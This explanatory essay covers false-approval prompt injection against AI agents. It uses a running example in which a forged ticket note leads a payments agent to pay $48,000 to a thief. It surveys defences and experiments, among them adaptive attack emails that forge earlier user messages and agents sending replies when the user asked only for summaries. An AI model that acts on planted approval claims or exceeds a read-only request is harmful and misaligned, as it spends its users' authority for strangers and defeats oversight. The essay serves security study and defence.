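# False approvals in multi-turn prompt injection of AI agents

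## How an agent comes to act on an approval nobody gave

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, changing a record or paying an invoice. The people who deploy it usually want some of those actions to wait for a human decision. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a guide for users of its products, describes agents that ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase. In a company, the decision often belongs to somebody outside the conversation, such as a manager or a finance director, and the agent reads about it in an email, a ticket or a note in a record. Prompt injection is the practice of planting text that leads a language model to do something its user did not ask for. An attacker who can write in a place the agent reads can use it to report an approval that nobody gave.

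An agent can correctly hold back at first because nobody has approved the action, then go ahead later in the same session because it has since read a false claim that someone did.

### The held invoice

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department asks a payments agent to pay the open supplier invoices and tells it that any invoice above $10,000 needs the finance director's approval. The agent lists the invoices and pays four small ones. It correctly holds one for $48,000, because it has found no sign that the director approved it, and reports the hold to the clerk.

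She then asks for a list of supplier contracts that run out this quarter, and the agent supplies it. Her third message asks it to work through the open tickets from suppliers and answer what it can. In one ticket, somebody has added a note saying that the finance director has approved the $48,000 payment to the supplier's new bank details. The agent pays the money into that account, which belongs to whoever wrote the note. The director knows nothing about the payment.

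A turn is one message from the user and all that the agent does in reply, so this session has three. A step is one tool call within a turn. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, describe the cycle behind each step. The host, meaning the software around the model, shows the model a set of tool definitions; the model writes out a structured call; the host executes it; and the result comes back as text that can influence what the model does next. All the text that the model has before it when it decides on its next move is its context. A session is a continuous run of turns that share one context, and in the simplest case that context only grows:

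| Turn | Text that enters the context | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions for the payments agent | The company that deployed it |
| 1 | Request to clear invoices, with the $10,000 rule | The clerk |
| 1 | Invoice records | Suppliers and accounts staff |
| 1 | Confirmations of four small payments | The payment system |
| 1 | Report that the $48,000 invoice is on hold | The agent |
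| 2 | Request for a list of expiring contracts | The clerk |
| 2 | Contract records | Purchasing staff |
| 2 | The list | The agent |
| 3 | Request to answer supplier tickets | The clerk |
| 3 | Ticket with the note on the approval and the new bank details | The supplier, help-desk staff, or a stranger whose email the system turns into a ticket |
| 3 | Payment call for $48,000 | The agent |
| 3 | Confirmation of the payment | The payment system |

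The model's context contains the top five rows after the first turn, the top eight after the second, and all twelve after the third. The finance director, the only person who can approve this invoice, wrote none of them.

### An approval and a claim that there was one

An approval is permission for a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it. To approve the payment, the director would have had to consider the supplier, the amount and the account, and agree. An approval claim is text stating that someone gave an approval. The note in the ticket is an approval claim, and its wording could be the same in each of three cases. A help-desk employee might have telephoned the director and recorded her answer correctly. He might have misheard her, in which case the claim is false but there is no attacker. Or a fraudster might have made it up.

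The new bank details also matter because an approval covers a particular action. The director's agreement to pay this supplier at its usual account would not extend to an account she had never seen. The note contains two claims, one about her decision and one about where the money should go. If an agent phoned her office and asked only whether she had approved the $48,000 invoice, the office could truthfully say yes and the agent could still send the money to the thief.

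An agent that disregards every approval claim it reads will fail to act on the real ones. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. That approval needs checking, but a defence that cuts the agent off from all outside content will block the refund even when the approval is real. The paper also points out that approvals keep arriving and authorisations keep expiring while agents work on long tasks. The clerk's rule likewise makes the payment depend on a decision the director had not yet made when she wrote it, so an agent that could never accept news of that decision would never pay the supplier. Even if the clerk came back and typed that the director had agreed, she would be passing on a claim, though it would be known to come from the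 person who set the rule.

So the agent has to judge some claims from text. When it can't check them, a true note and a false one can look identical to it, which limits how well any policy can judge them.

### A missing fact in place of a command

According to IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two types of prompt injection: direct, in which a user types a prompt that causes the model to take unintended or unauthorised actions, and indirect, in which the hostile text reaches the model inside other material. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker who has no access to an application plants prompts in data that the application will probably retrieve. The invoice case is indirect injection by this definition, because the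 clerk is honest and the hostile text arrives in the ticket.

But most descriptions of indirect injection involve a command. In a typical example from Fortune (2025), an attacker hides commands in a web page, perhaps in text that human readers can't see, and these override the user's instructions and direct the agent to share her emails or drain her bank account. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be a ticket that orders it to disregard the clerk's rule and pay. The agent would then face conflicting instructions from its user and the ticket. In principle, it should clearly follow the user's, though training it to do so may be hard.

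The approval note creates no such conflict. The payment follows from three premises, and the attacker had to supply only one:

1. The clerk wants the open invoices paid (the clerk, turn 1).
2. The agent may pay an invoice above $10,000 only once the finance director has approved it (the clerk, turn 1).
3. The finance director has approved this one (the ticket, turn 3).

The clerk gave the agent both the order to pay and the rule. At the end of the first turn, only the approval that the rule requires was missing. The note supplies a false approval and contains no instructions. An agent that then pays has reasoned correctly from a false premise and applied the rule as written. Someone who later reads through the session will find a rule, a hold, an approval and a payment in the proper order, whereas an agent that obeyed a hidden command would have visibly broken the rule.

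*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, lists three types of principal, the parties on whose behalf the model acts: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Tool results, documents and search results are instead "conversational inputs", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information it has no duty to obey. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, similarly gives every instruction an authority level, which helps settle conflicts between sources. Both schemes deal well with hidden commands, but neither settles the invoice case, because the rule there required only information, and an agent can act on the note even when it correctly treats it as information.

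The agent must still judge how far to trust the information. Anthropic says Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of an unreliable website. A company's own ticketing system fits neither example well, because the software is as reliable as any other business tool but strangers may be able to write in it. Another principle in the same document seems more useful. When text in a user's message is presented as coming from the operator or Anthropic, and nothing verifies it, Claude should be warier of text that would expand what it may do than of text that would make it more cautious. Applied to tickets, this would let an agent readily act on a note that the director had cancelled the payment, but give it a reason to check a note that she had allowed it.

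According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as a direct instruction edited into a Wikipedia article. Models got better at resisting those, and the attacks that now work best in practice look more like social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts. In one example, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email posing as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring claimed that the recipient's assistant already had full authorisation to retrieve and process employee profiles. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, but that figure covers only this email and one user request, which asked for deep research into the day's messages. The email also contained many instructions, so it is unclear how much the claim of authorisation contributed. OpenAI compares detecting such messages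 to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A false approval can fit in a single message, as in the travel refund email, and a crude command can turn up in the tenth turn. The longer session adds an earlier, correct refusal. By the time the payments agent opens the ticket, its context contains an unfinished payment and the exact condition for finishing it. The clerk has moved on to supplier queries and has no reason to expect a payment. A safety test that ended after the first turn would have recorded this agent as following the rule.

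### Who someone is and what they may permit

Most companies that let software move money already have many ordinary security checks. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds that are easy to confuse. Authentication establishes identity, such as whether a person is the clerk or a program is the company's payments agent. Authorisation determines whether a particular action is allowed under the current policy and what the responsible people have delegated.

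In the invoice case, authentication can succeed at every point. The clerk has logged in with her own password, the agent holds a valid credential for the payment system, and the ticket comes from the company's ticketing system. Suppose the system also verifies that a help-desk employee wrote the note. He still has no authority to approve a $48,000 payment, and verifying that he wrote the note doesn't show that the director agreed to anything.

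Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led to use its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the thief cannot pay himself from the company's account, so the note gets the agent to do it. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of this problem and suggest keeping two maps of any agent system. One traces authority from the people who hold it, through the agent, to the tools. The other traces provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. A ticketing system or an email inbox appears on both maps because it is a tool the agent has permission to use and also an entry point for text from outsiders. The two maps have to be read together when the agent calls a tool. For the $48,000 payment, they would show that the agent used authority from the clerk and her company because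 of text from an unknown author.

They conclude that a model's decision to call a tool never amounts to authorisation. The model proposes an action, and the system around it must still decide whether to allow it. In the invoice example, the system makes no such check. The $10,000 rule exists only as a sentence in the context, and the payment system accepts any call with a valid credential. The rule is therefore applied only by the model, which also reads the ticket.

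### Four things called "multi-turn"

Studies of attacks on agents use the word "multi-turn" loosely, and results under that label may concern quite different situations.

In the invoice example, "multi-turn" means several user turns. The clerk sends three messages, and a rule from the first still governs what the agent should do in the third. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 scenarios of this type, with no attacker in them. In each, a user first permits the agent to handle a range of requests from another person. That person then makes one, three, five or ten requests within the range, and finally one outside it. The three models they tested carried out fewer of the final requests when they had seen the legitimate ones first, so a longer session does not necessarily make an agent more likely to exceed its permission.

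"Multi-turn" can also mean several tool steps within one turn. A single message may set off dozens of calls, so if the clerk had asked for the invoices and the tickets together, the agent could have held the payment at its sixth step and made it at its eleventh. The two versions are much alike for the model, since the note enters the context after the hold in both. But with separate turns, the clerk gets a report that the invoice is on hold and a chance to do something about it, whereas with one long turn she may learn of the hold and the payment in the same reply.

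An attacker can also make repeated attempts. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an email assistant and revise them based on its responses, for up to 15 rounds in each of three independent series. Here the attacker learns from the history, so the procedure could work even against an agent that met every email with a blank context. It therefore gives little evidence about the effect of long sessions themselves. It also complicates the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, because a researcher may count either each email or each whole series as an attempt, and a series of 15 emails offers many more chances than one. One tactic from the same experiment blurs the categories further, because it put a fake history of several turns into a single email. The attacking model forged a message from the user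 and dated it after an earlier restriction.

Finally, the word may cover effects across sessions. Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that the host loads into later contexts. Surapani and colleagues' threat model includes attacks through persistent memory that influence later tool calls. After the third turn, the payments agent might save a note that the director has approved new bank details for this supplier. A month later, the clerk opens a new session and asks for the invoices again. The context no longer contains the ticket or the hold, but it does contain the note, which the agent itself wrote.

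## Why text alone cannot prove that permission was given

A note in the agent's memory is no better evidence of permission than the ticket it came from. Both are text, and anyone who can write to either one can produce the same words whether or not the finance director agreed. Researchers give three explanations for why agents act on such text: the model confuses data with instructions, the agent uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none, or the agent misjudges the situation it is acting in. These explanations overlap a good deal, but they point to different remedies.

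### Instructions hidden in data

The usual explanation of prompt injection is that the system fails to keep instructions separate from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, supports this explanation by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field such as the name box on a web form, and a carelessly written program runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database cannot interpret the data as an instruction.

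A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. The clerk's rule and a stranger's ticket are both part of that sequence. Developers can mark the ticket as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

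Even if an agent perfectly separated data from instructions, the approval note could still deceive it, because an agent can act on a false statement that it correctly treats as data. Databases have the same limit. If a thief types the director's name into a form's approver field, a parameterised query will store the name correctly, and a program that pays whenever that field is filled in will pay the thief.

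Stopping all outside text from influencing what the agent does would block the forged note, but it would also block genuine ones, as with the travel refund. A defender of this account could still propose it, on the grounds that any text which changes the agent's actions is in effect an instruction, whatever its grammar. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that messages from third parties, the agent's memory and its skill files (stored instructions for particular tasks) are instructional by design, so an agent that could take nothing from them would be much less useful. The narrower version of the account, in which a filter looks for hidden commands, misses the note because it contains no command. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiments, two such filters did about as well as guessing at detecting false claims of authority.

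### A deputy with two masters

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a short story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Hardy describes the story as nearly true.

The events took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating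 system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds that each one fails. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to name one. It can't refuse every file in its own directory either, since somebody with legitimate access might want output there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a programmer would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its licence and the customer who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use.

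Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's. With the customer's authority selected, a request to open the billing file would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the scheme covered only files. Hardy came to favour capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his output file. He could easily learn the billing file's name, but he would have no capability for it. Security researchers call the opposite arrangement ambient authority, in which a program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow it based on which program made the request.

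The payments agent has ambient authority. Its credential covers every supplier payment, so to make a payment it only has to name an amount and an account. Surapani and colleagues list three differences that make agents harder to protect than the compiler. A model's choices depend on the text it is given and partly on chance, whereas the compiler followed fixed code. An agent may receive its authority through a chain of people, programs and services. And the attacker doesn't have to make an explicit request, because his text can arrive inside a document the agent opened for another purpose.

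In their example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The second agent has a valid credential and pays. The payment service can identify the caller but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

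*After the identity fix* (2026), an SC Media commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, says that the usual controls can verify which agent is calling, what it may access, whose authority it is using and what has changed since it logged in, but not whether anybody asked for the action. It proposes a signed record of the user's request, which the tool compares with the operation it is about to perform. In the held invoice case, though, the clerk had asked for all the open invoices to be paid, so a record made from that first message would probably match the payment to the thief.

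The capability remedy makes it matter much less whether the agent is fooled. If the payment system required an approval object that only the director could issue, an agent fooled by the ticket would still have nothing to present. But in their review, Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this requirement all the way from the user to the tool. David C passes on a simpler rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the payments agent would lose its power to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's ticket.

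The confused deputy account fits the invoice case less well. Hardy's compiler used its licence for a job unrelated to it. The payments agent uses the clerk's authority for the purpose she gave it, and its only mistake is to treat the condition she set as met. It could correctly state whose authority it was using and still send the money to the thief.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, put the fault in permissions that stay fixed while the agent's trustworthiness changes. They divide an agent's work into belief, intention and permission: it forms a picture of the world from what it reads, makes a plan, and then meets the limits that the system sets. Their test for an action is a ratio,

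(trust in the beliefs × trust in the intention) ÷ risk of the action,

and the system compares it with two thresholds. Above the higher one, the agent may act alone. Between the two, a person must confirm, and below the lower one the system blocks the action.

Suppose, using invented scores, that the risk of the $48,000 payment is 0.5 and trust in the agent's intention is 0.9. If the director has entered her approval in the payment system under her own login, trust in the agent's belief that she approved the payment might be 0.9, making the ratio 1.62. If the approval appears only in a ticket, that trust might be 0.2, making the ratio 0.36. A system that checks only credentials would treat the two cases alike, because the agent's credential is equally valid in both. The ratio distinguishes them correctly, provided that somebody can produce the scores. A score based on the note's wording would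 be nearly useless because the forger chooses the wording, so the score would have to depend on where the note came from.

The survey also proves that no program can determine in advance, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will ever break a fixed set of permissions. The proof constructs an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion if and only if that program eventually stops. A perfect checker of agents would therefore also reveal whether any given program stops, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no general method can do this. A payment system doesn't need to predict what every possible agent will do, because it can examine each payment when the call arrives and refuse it. It has difficulty with the invoice because the text doesn't establish whether permission was given.

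### A misjudged context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw their account from privacy theory. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy holds when information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting, a theory she calls contextual integrity. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy. Landlords expect tenants to disclose their finances, and this doesn't violate anyone's privacy, but most people would not ask a colleague about her salary.

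Such a norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject of the information, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the information may move). Nissenbaum insists that all five must be specified before anyone can judge whether a practice respects privacy. A street camera, for example, changes the transmission principle, though its defenders may argue that passers-by were always visible to anyone. People on a street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera.

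Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend this from disclosures to all actions by treating an action as a flow from whoever requests it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The table gives the parameter values for the payment that the note prompts.

| Parameter | Question about the payment | If the note is true | If a thief wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | A help-desk employee, passing on the director's decision | The thief |
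| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The supplier | The thief |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The company and its supplier | The company and its supplier |
| Information type | What is the action? | Payment of a supplier's invoice | Transfer of $48,000 to a stranger |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority? | The clerk's rule, which the director's approval satisfies | The clerk's rule, which nothing satisfies |

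The agent sees the third column in both cases. On this account, many attacks that look different work by supplying a false value for a parameter that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Text made to look as if it came from the system supplies a false sender, and an invented approval supplies a false transmission principle. An attacker can also try to influence the agent's judgement of what is legitimate without falsifying any parameter, for instance by arguing that a delay would harm the user.

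The three accounts differ on mistakes made in good faith. Suppose the help-desk employee misheard the director and recorded an approval that she never gave. The ticket contains no hidden instruction, and nobody is using the agent's authority for his own ends. Only under the contextual account is this the same failure as the fraud. That seems right, because the agent has the same evidence and makes the same error in both cases.

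The contextual account also gives the least specific guidance on what to do next, so an engineer who just wants to stop the payment will get more help from Hardy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves warn against mistaking it for a solution. An agent can correctly identify the transmission principle as the parameter in doubt and still not know whether the director agreed. The theory also depends on there being a norm, which is easy to establish when the clerk has written one down and much harder when a user has casually told an agent to look after her email.

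### What an approval has to cover

For that engineer, Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, list what a service would need to check. They write the authorisation for an action as a tuple, an ordered list of fields:

C = (u, p, r, a, d, q)

Here u is the requester, p the approver, r the resource, a the action, d the destination and q the purpose. The paper examines agents and services that treat an approval as sufficient without checking that all six fit the operation. In its experiments, an agent obtained an approval token, a string of characters that stands for a permission, and a document service accepted the token as sufficient. The paper does not present the six fields as a new model of access control, since well-designed services would normally check them.

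For the $48,000 payment, the context holds this evidence:

| Field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The clerk, through the agent | Her login and her first message |
| Approver | The finance director | The note alone |
| Resource | The $48,000 invoice | The invoice record |
| Action | Pay it in full | The clerk's first message |
| Destination | The new bank account | The note alone |
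| Purpose | Settle a supplier's bill | The invoice record, if the invoice is genuine |

The note is the only evidence for the approver and the destination. The other four fields are better supported, but only as a description of what the clerk requested. An approval is a single decision about all six fields together, and nothing outside the note suggests that the director made one. An approval for the supplier's usual account would match the agent's payment in five fields but not the destination.

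### Between the check and the payment

The tuple has no field for time, so an approval can match on all six fields and still be out of date. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay. A credential may still be valid after the agent has finished the task that justified it, or the user may have changed her mind. A call that was legitimate as the first step of a task may also no longer be legitimate as the fiftieth. They would have a system track when someone gave an approval, when the system last checked the policy, how often the agent has already acted and whether anyone has withdrawn permission.

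Programmers call a general form of this problem the gap between time of check and time of use (TOCTOU). A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines such gaps between an agent's tool calls. It goes through every ordered pair of the agent's tools and uses a language model to label the pairs in which the first call checks something the second relies on. For the payments agent, one such pair would be looking up a supplier's bank details and then sending money, because anybody who edited the record in between could redirect the payment. One remedy is to combine the two tools into a single operation.

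The gap can also open within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) looks at agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent chooses its target from the page at one moment and clicks a little later. If the page changes in between, the same click may do something else. For example, an agent that had chosen the button for the supplier's usual account could press the one for another account.

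The forged approval differs from this pattern in one respect. In an ordinary gap, the check gives a correct result and the facts then change. In the invoice case, only the agent's text changed, and the director had still approved nothing by turn 3. The agent looked for an approval in turn 1 and correctly found none, but in turn 3 it accepted a report of one instead of checking again.

Timing matters more once a company verifies approvals. Suppose that at ten o'clock the director confirms a payment to the account on file, at eleven someone changes the account on file, and at noon the agent pays. Her confirmation is genuine and the agent uses the account on file, but the money goes to the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that something outside the model should check each call at the moment of use.

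### Two states that look the same

When the agent has no such check, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can save it from error. Their proof concerns pairs of situations that the agent can't tell apart. Applied to the invoice, it goes like this:

1. Take two states of the world. In w⁺, the director has approved payment to the new account and a help-desk employee has recorded her decision in the ticket. In w⁻, she has approved nothing and a thief wrote the note.
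2. The agent's observation, o, has a verified part and an unverified part. The clerk's login and the invoice record belong to the verified part, and the note to the unverified part. Each part is identical in w⁺ and w⁻.
3. A policy gives, for each observation, the probability that the agent acts. Since o is the same in both states, the agent pays with the same probability p in both.
4. In w⁻ the agent ought to hold the payment, so the forged claim succeeds with probability p. In w⁺ it ought to pay, so it blocks a genuine approval with probability 1 − p.
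5. The two probabilities of error add up to p + (1 − p) = 1. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more, and an agent that always responds in the same way to the same observation is certain to make one of the two errors.

The observation includes everything the agent has when it decides: the session history, its memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks. A longer history or a more intelligent model helps only by revealing a difference between the two states. If a misspelt name or an odd time of day distinguishes them, the theorem no longer applies to that pair. But a forger can try to remove such differences, and genuine notes sometimes contain misspellings too.

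An agent with p = 0 never acts on a forged note, but it also never acts on a real one that looks the same, so the proof does not imply that half of all attacks must succeed. The same trade-off applies to a simple ten-line program with the same observations because the proof, unlike the worries about undecidability, does not depend on the model being unpredictable.

The argument can be extended informally from facts to judgements. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. Confirming serves the user if the story is true, but if somebody invented it, the appeal is an attack. The clerk's rule makes no exception for urgency, so an agent that applied it strictly would be safe from this kind of attack. The rule does not protect a user who has left the agent to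 do whatever seems appropriate.

### What it costs to guess

The theorem gives both errors equal weight, but a company would not. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the payments agent reads 100 approval notes, each for a $48,000 invoice. Of these, 95 are genuine and 5 are forged, and the agent can't tell which. Each payment on a forged note loses $48,000. Each genuine payment the agent holds back costs $200 in delay. A call to the director costs $10 and always reveals whether the note is genuine.

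| Policy | Loss on forged notes | Cost of delays | Calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on every note (p = 1) | $240,000 | $0 | $0 | $240,000 |
| Pay on half, at random (p = 0.5) | $120,000 | $9,500 | $0 | $129,500 |
| Hold every payment (p = 0) | $0 | $19,000 | $0 | $19,000 |
| Call about every note | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The figures for p = 0.5 are averages. Without calls, the expected cost is 240,000p + 19,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 19,000 + 221,000p. This rises with p, so the agent does best to hold everything. A compromise between trust and suspicion has an expected cost between those of full trust and full suspicion.

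With fewer forgeries, trust would pay. Let f be the share of notes that are forged. Paying on a note costs 48,000f on average, and holding it costs 200(1 − f). The two are equal when

48,000f = 200(1 − f), so f = 200 ÷ 48,200 ≈ 0.0041

or about 0.4%, one forged note in 241. Below that share, it is cheaper to pay on every note, and above it, to hold every payment. The size of the payment makes a large difference. For an invoice of $500 with the same cost of delay, the break-even share is 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%, which is a fair argument for rules like the clerk's that ask for approval only above some amount.

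However, the share of forgeries will not stay the same. A company that saw one forgery in a thousand notes and told its agent to pay on all of them would be right on last year's figures, but thieves who found out would send more. Each success would earn them $48,000, so they would have good reason to continue well after the share of forgeries passed one in 241.

Calling the director is cheaper than paying blindly when more than about one note in 4,800 is forged (48,000f > 10), and cheaper than holding every payment when fewer than 95% are forged. This result depends heavily on the assumption that calls always reveal the truth. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many approval requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad, standing permissions. A director who takes a hundred calls may well start to agree without listening.

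### What verification changes

The call lets the agent tell the proof's two states apart, because the director answers yes in w⁺ and no in w⁻. The theorem therefore no longer applies to this pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian claim only that no policy can avoid both errors where an indistinguishable pair exists, not that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that an adversary can always construct a context in which a forbidden action appears legitimate, but the proof does not establish this.

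The argument for the bolder claim is informal. An agent could check a cryptographic signature, ask its user or consult outside records, but each of these methods covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new contexts without limit. This is persuasive for a general assistant with loose instructions, which may have to weigh any reason anyone gives it, but much less so for the $48,000 payment. Whatever story the thief tells, he gets paid only if the payment system accepts that the director agreed to the payment and that she agreed to send it to this account. A company can list its high-impact actions and arrange a check for each one without foreseeing every story.

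The check must use a channel that the attacker can't write to. If the agent takes the director's telephone number from the ticket, the thief can answer the call and give the same answer she would have given in w⁺. The two states would then look identical again, and the context would also contain a confirmation.

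## Experiments with a false approval in a single message

The theorem shows that an agent that can't check a claim of approval runs some risk of error, but not which error real agents make or how often. Researchers have measured this by giving an agent one message that claims permission and recording what it does next.

### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails to test an agent that manages a user's inbox and can send replies. The two emails in a pair differ in one clause and otherwise share the same body, which might be a note from the contracts department about a revised supplier agreement. In the authority-asserting version, the clause implies that the agent already has permission to reply, for example because a manager cleared it, a company policy covers it, or other people's agents have done the same. In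 the neutral version, the clause usually just invites a reply. Neither version tells the agent to ignore its instructions. Both mention an assistant or an automated reply, so those words alone don't distinguish the email that contains the claim.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first tested the emails alone, by running two of Meta's injection filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 of them. Each filter scores a text by how much it looks like an attack. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability here that a randomly chosen authority-asserting email scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2, so Prompt Guard scored the neutral email higher slightly more often than the reverse.

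This is a fair test, and it shows that the filters don't cover this kind of attack, but not that no filter could. A person who knew what to look for could probably sort most of the emails by whether they claim permission, but couldn't tell from an email alone whether the claim was false, because that depends on what the user has told the agent.

The second test added a user, who asked the agent only to summarize her emails in one condition and to reply to them in the other. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama-3.3-70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of the Llama model with extra training to resist prompt injection. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent sent an email.

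| Model | What the user asked for | Neutral email | Authority-asserting email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Reading only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B | Reading only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Replies | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | Replies | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The agent should never have sent anything when the user had asked only for a summary, so the rates of 54.0% and 88.2% are alarming. But the false claim added only 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for SecAlign. These increases are small, though unlikely to be due to chance, since each figure is based on thousands of emails. Even without the false claim, both models often failed to keep to a read-only request.

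The agent's standing instructions probably contributed to these rates. They told it to judge for itself whether a reply was appropriate and, if so, to send it without showing the user a draft or asking her first. The prompt that generated the emails was written on the assumption that the agent would do only what the user had explicitly requested. If the agent had been instructed to work that way, the rates might have been much lower.

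Surprisingly, the model with safety training did worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have taught it to resist the typical wording of an injection, which these emails lack. The training may also have been designed for cases where outside text never justifies an action, which conflicts with instructions that sometimes permit one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave both models about 4,300 cruder attack emails, written by people for a public competition, and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email. Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks but SecAlign only 54.6%, so the training seems to have made SecAlign worse at reporting attacks too. The request for warnings may have made both models more cautious, so this isn't a clean comparison between commands and claims.

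### An attacker who can revise

The original authority-asserting emails worked much less often on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested them in 150 randomly chosen scenarios in which the user hadn't asked for any replies, and the model sent an email in one (0.67%).

The researchers then ran their adaptive attack, in which a second instance of Sonnet 4.6 revised the emails on the advice of a judge model. They counted a scenario as a success if any of the three series of up to 15 emails made the agent send something. The success rate rose to 96.7%, or 145 of the 150 scenarios.

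The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the baseline allowed one email per scenario and the adaptive attack allowed up to 45. But the attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The attacker also had the agent's standing instructions, which an outsider would have to guess or discover, and the researchers' advice on which kinds of claim agents find most credible.

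The researchers then gave the best emails from these attacks, unchanged, to other models. The emails worked in 92.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4. For a company, these figures are arguably more worrying than the 96.7%, because a thief could practise on his own copy of an agent and then send the company a single email. Limiting how many emails an outsider can send would do little to stop this.

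The experiment used synthetic emails and a fairly bare agent. A real inbox contains years of correspondence, which might help an agent detect a forgery or help a forger write one. The standing instructions also discouraged the agent from asking the user, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with ordinary freedom to ask would have done so.

### Why the agent believed a quoted message

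Most successful attacks forged an earlier message from the user. For example, in one run the user had asked for a summary of emails about staff training. In the original email, a human resources coordinator asked for confirmation that the user's team had attended a course, and said that a colleague in compliance had cleared the agent to send it. The agent mentioned this in its summary, told the user that it had received no such instruction from her, and left the decision to her.

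The attacking model then made the permission appear to come from the user. Below the coordinator's new message, it added what looked like an older email in which she said that her agent dealt with such things. In its summary, the agent reminded the user of this remark and offered to send the confirmation, but still didn't send it. A vaguer version of the quote was less effective, because the agent pointed out that a formal audit record might not count as a routine matter. The agent sent the email in response to the third version, in which the quoted permission specifically covered this type of confirmation and the coordinator added that other departments had already replied.

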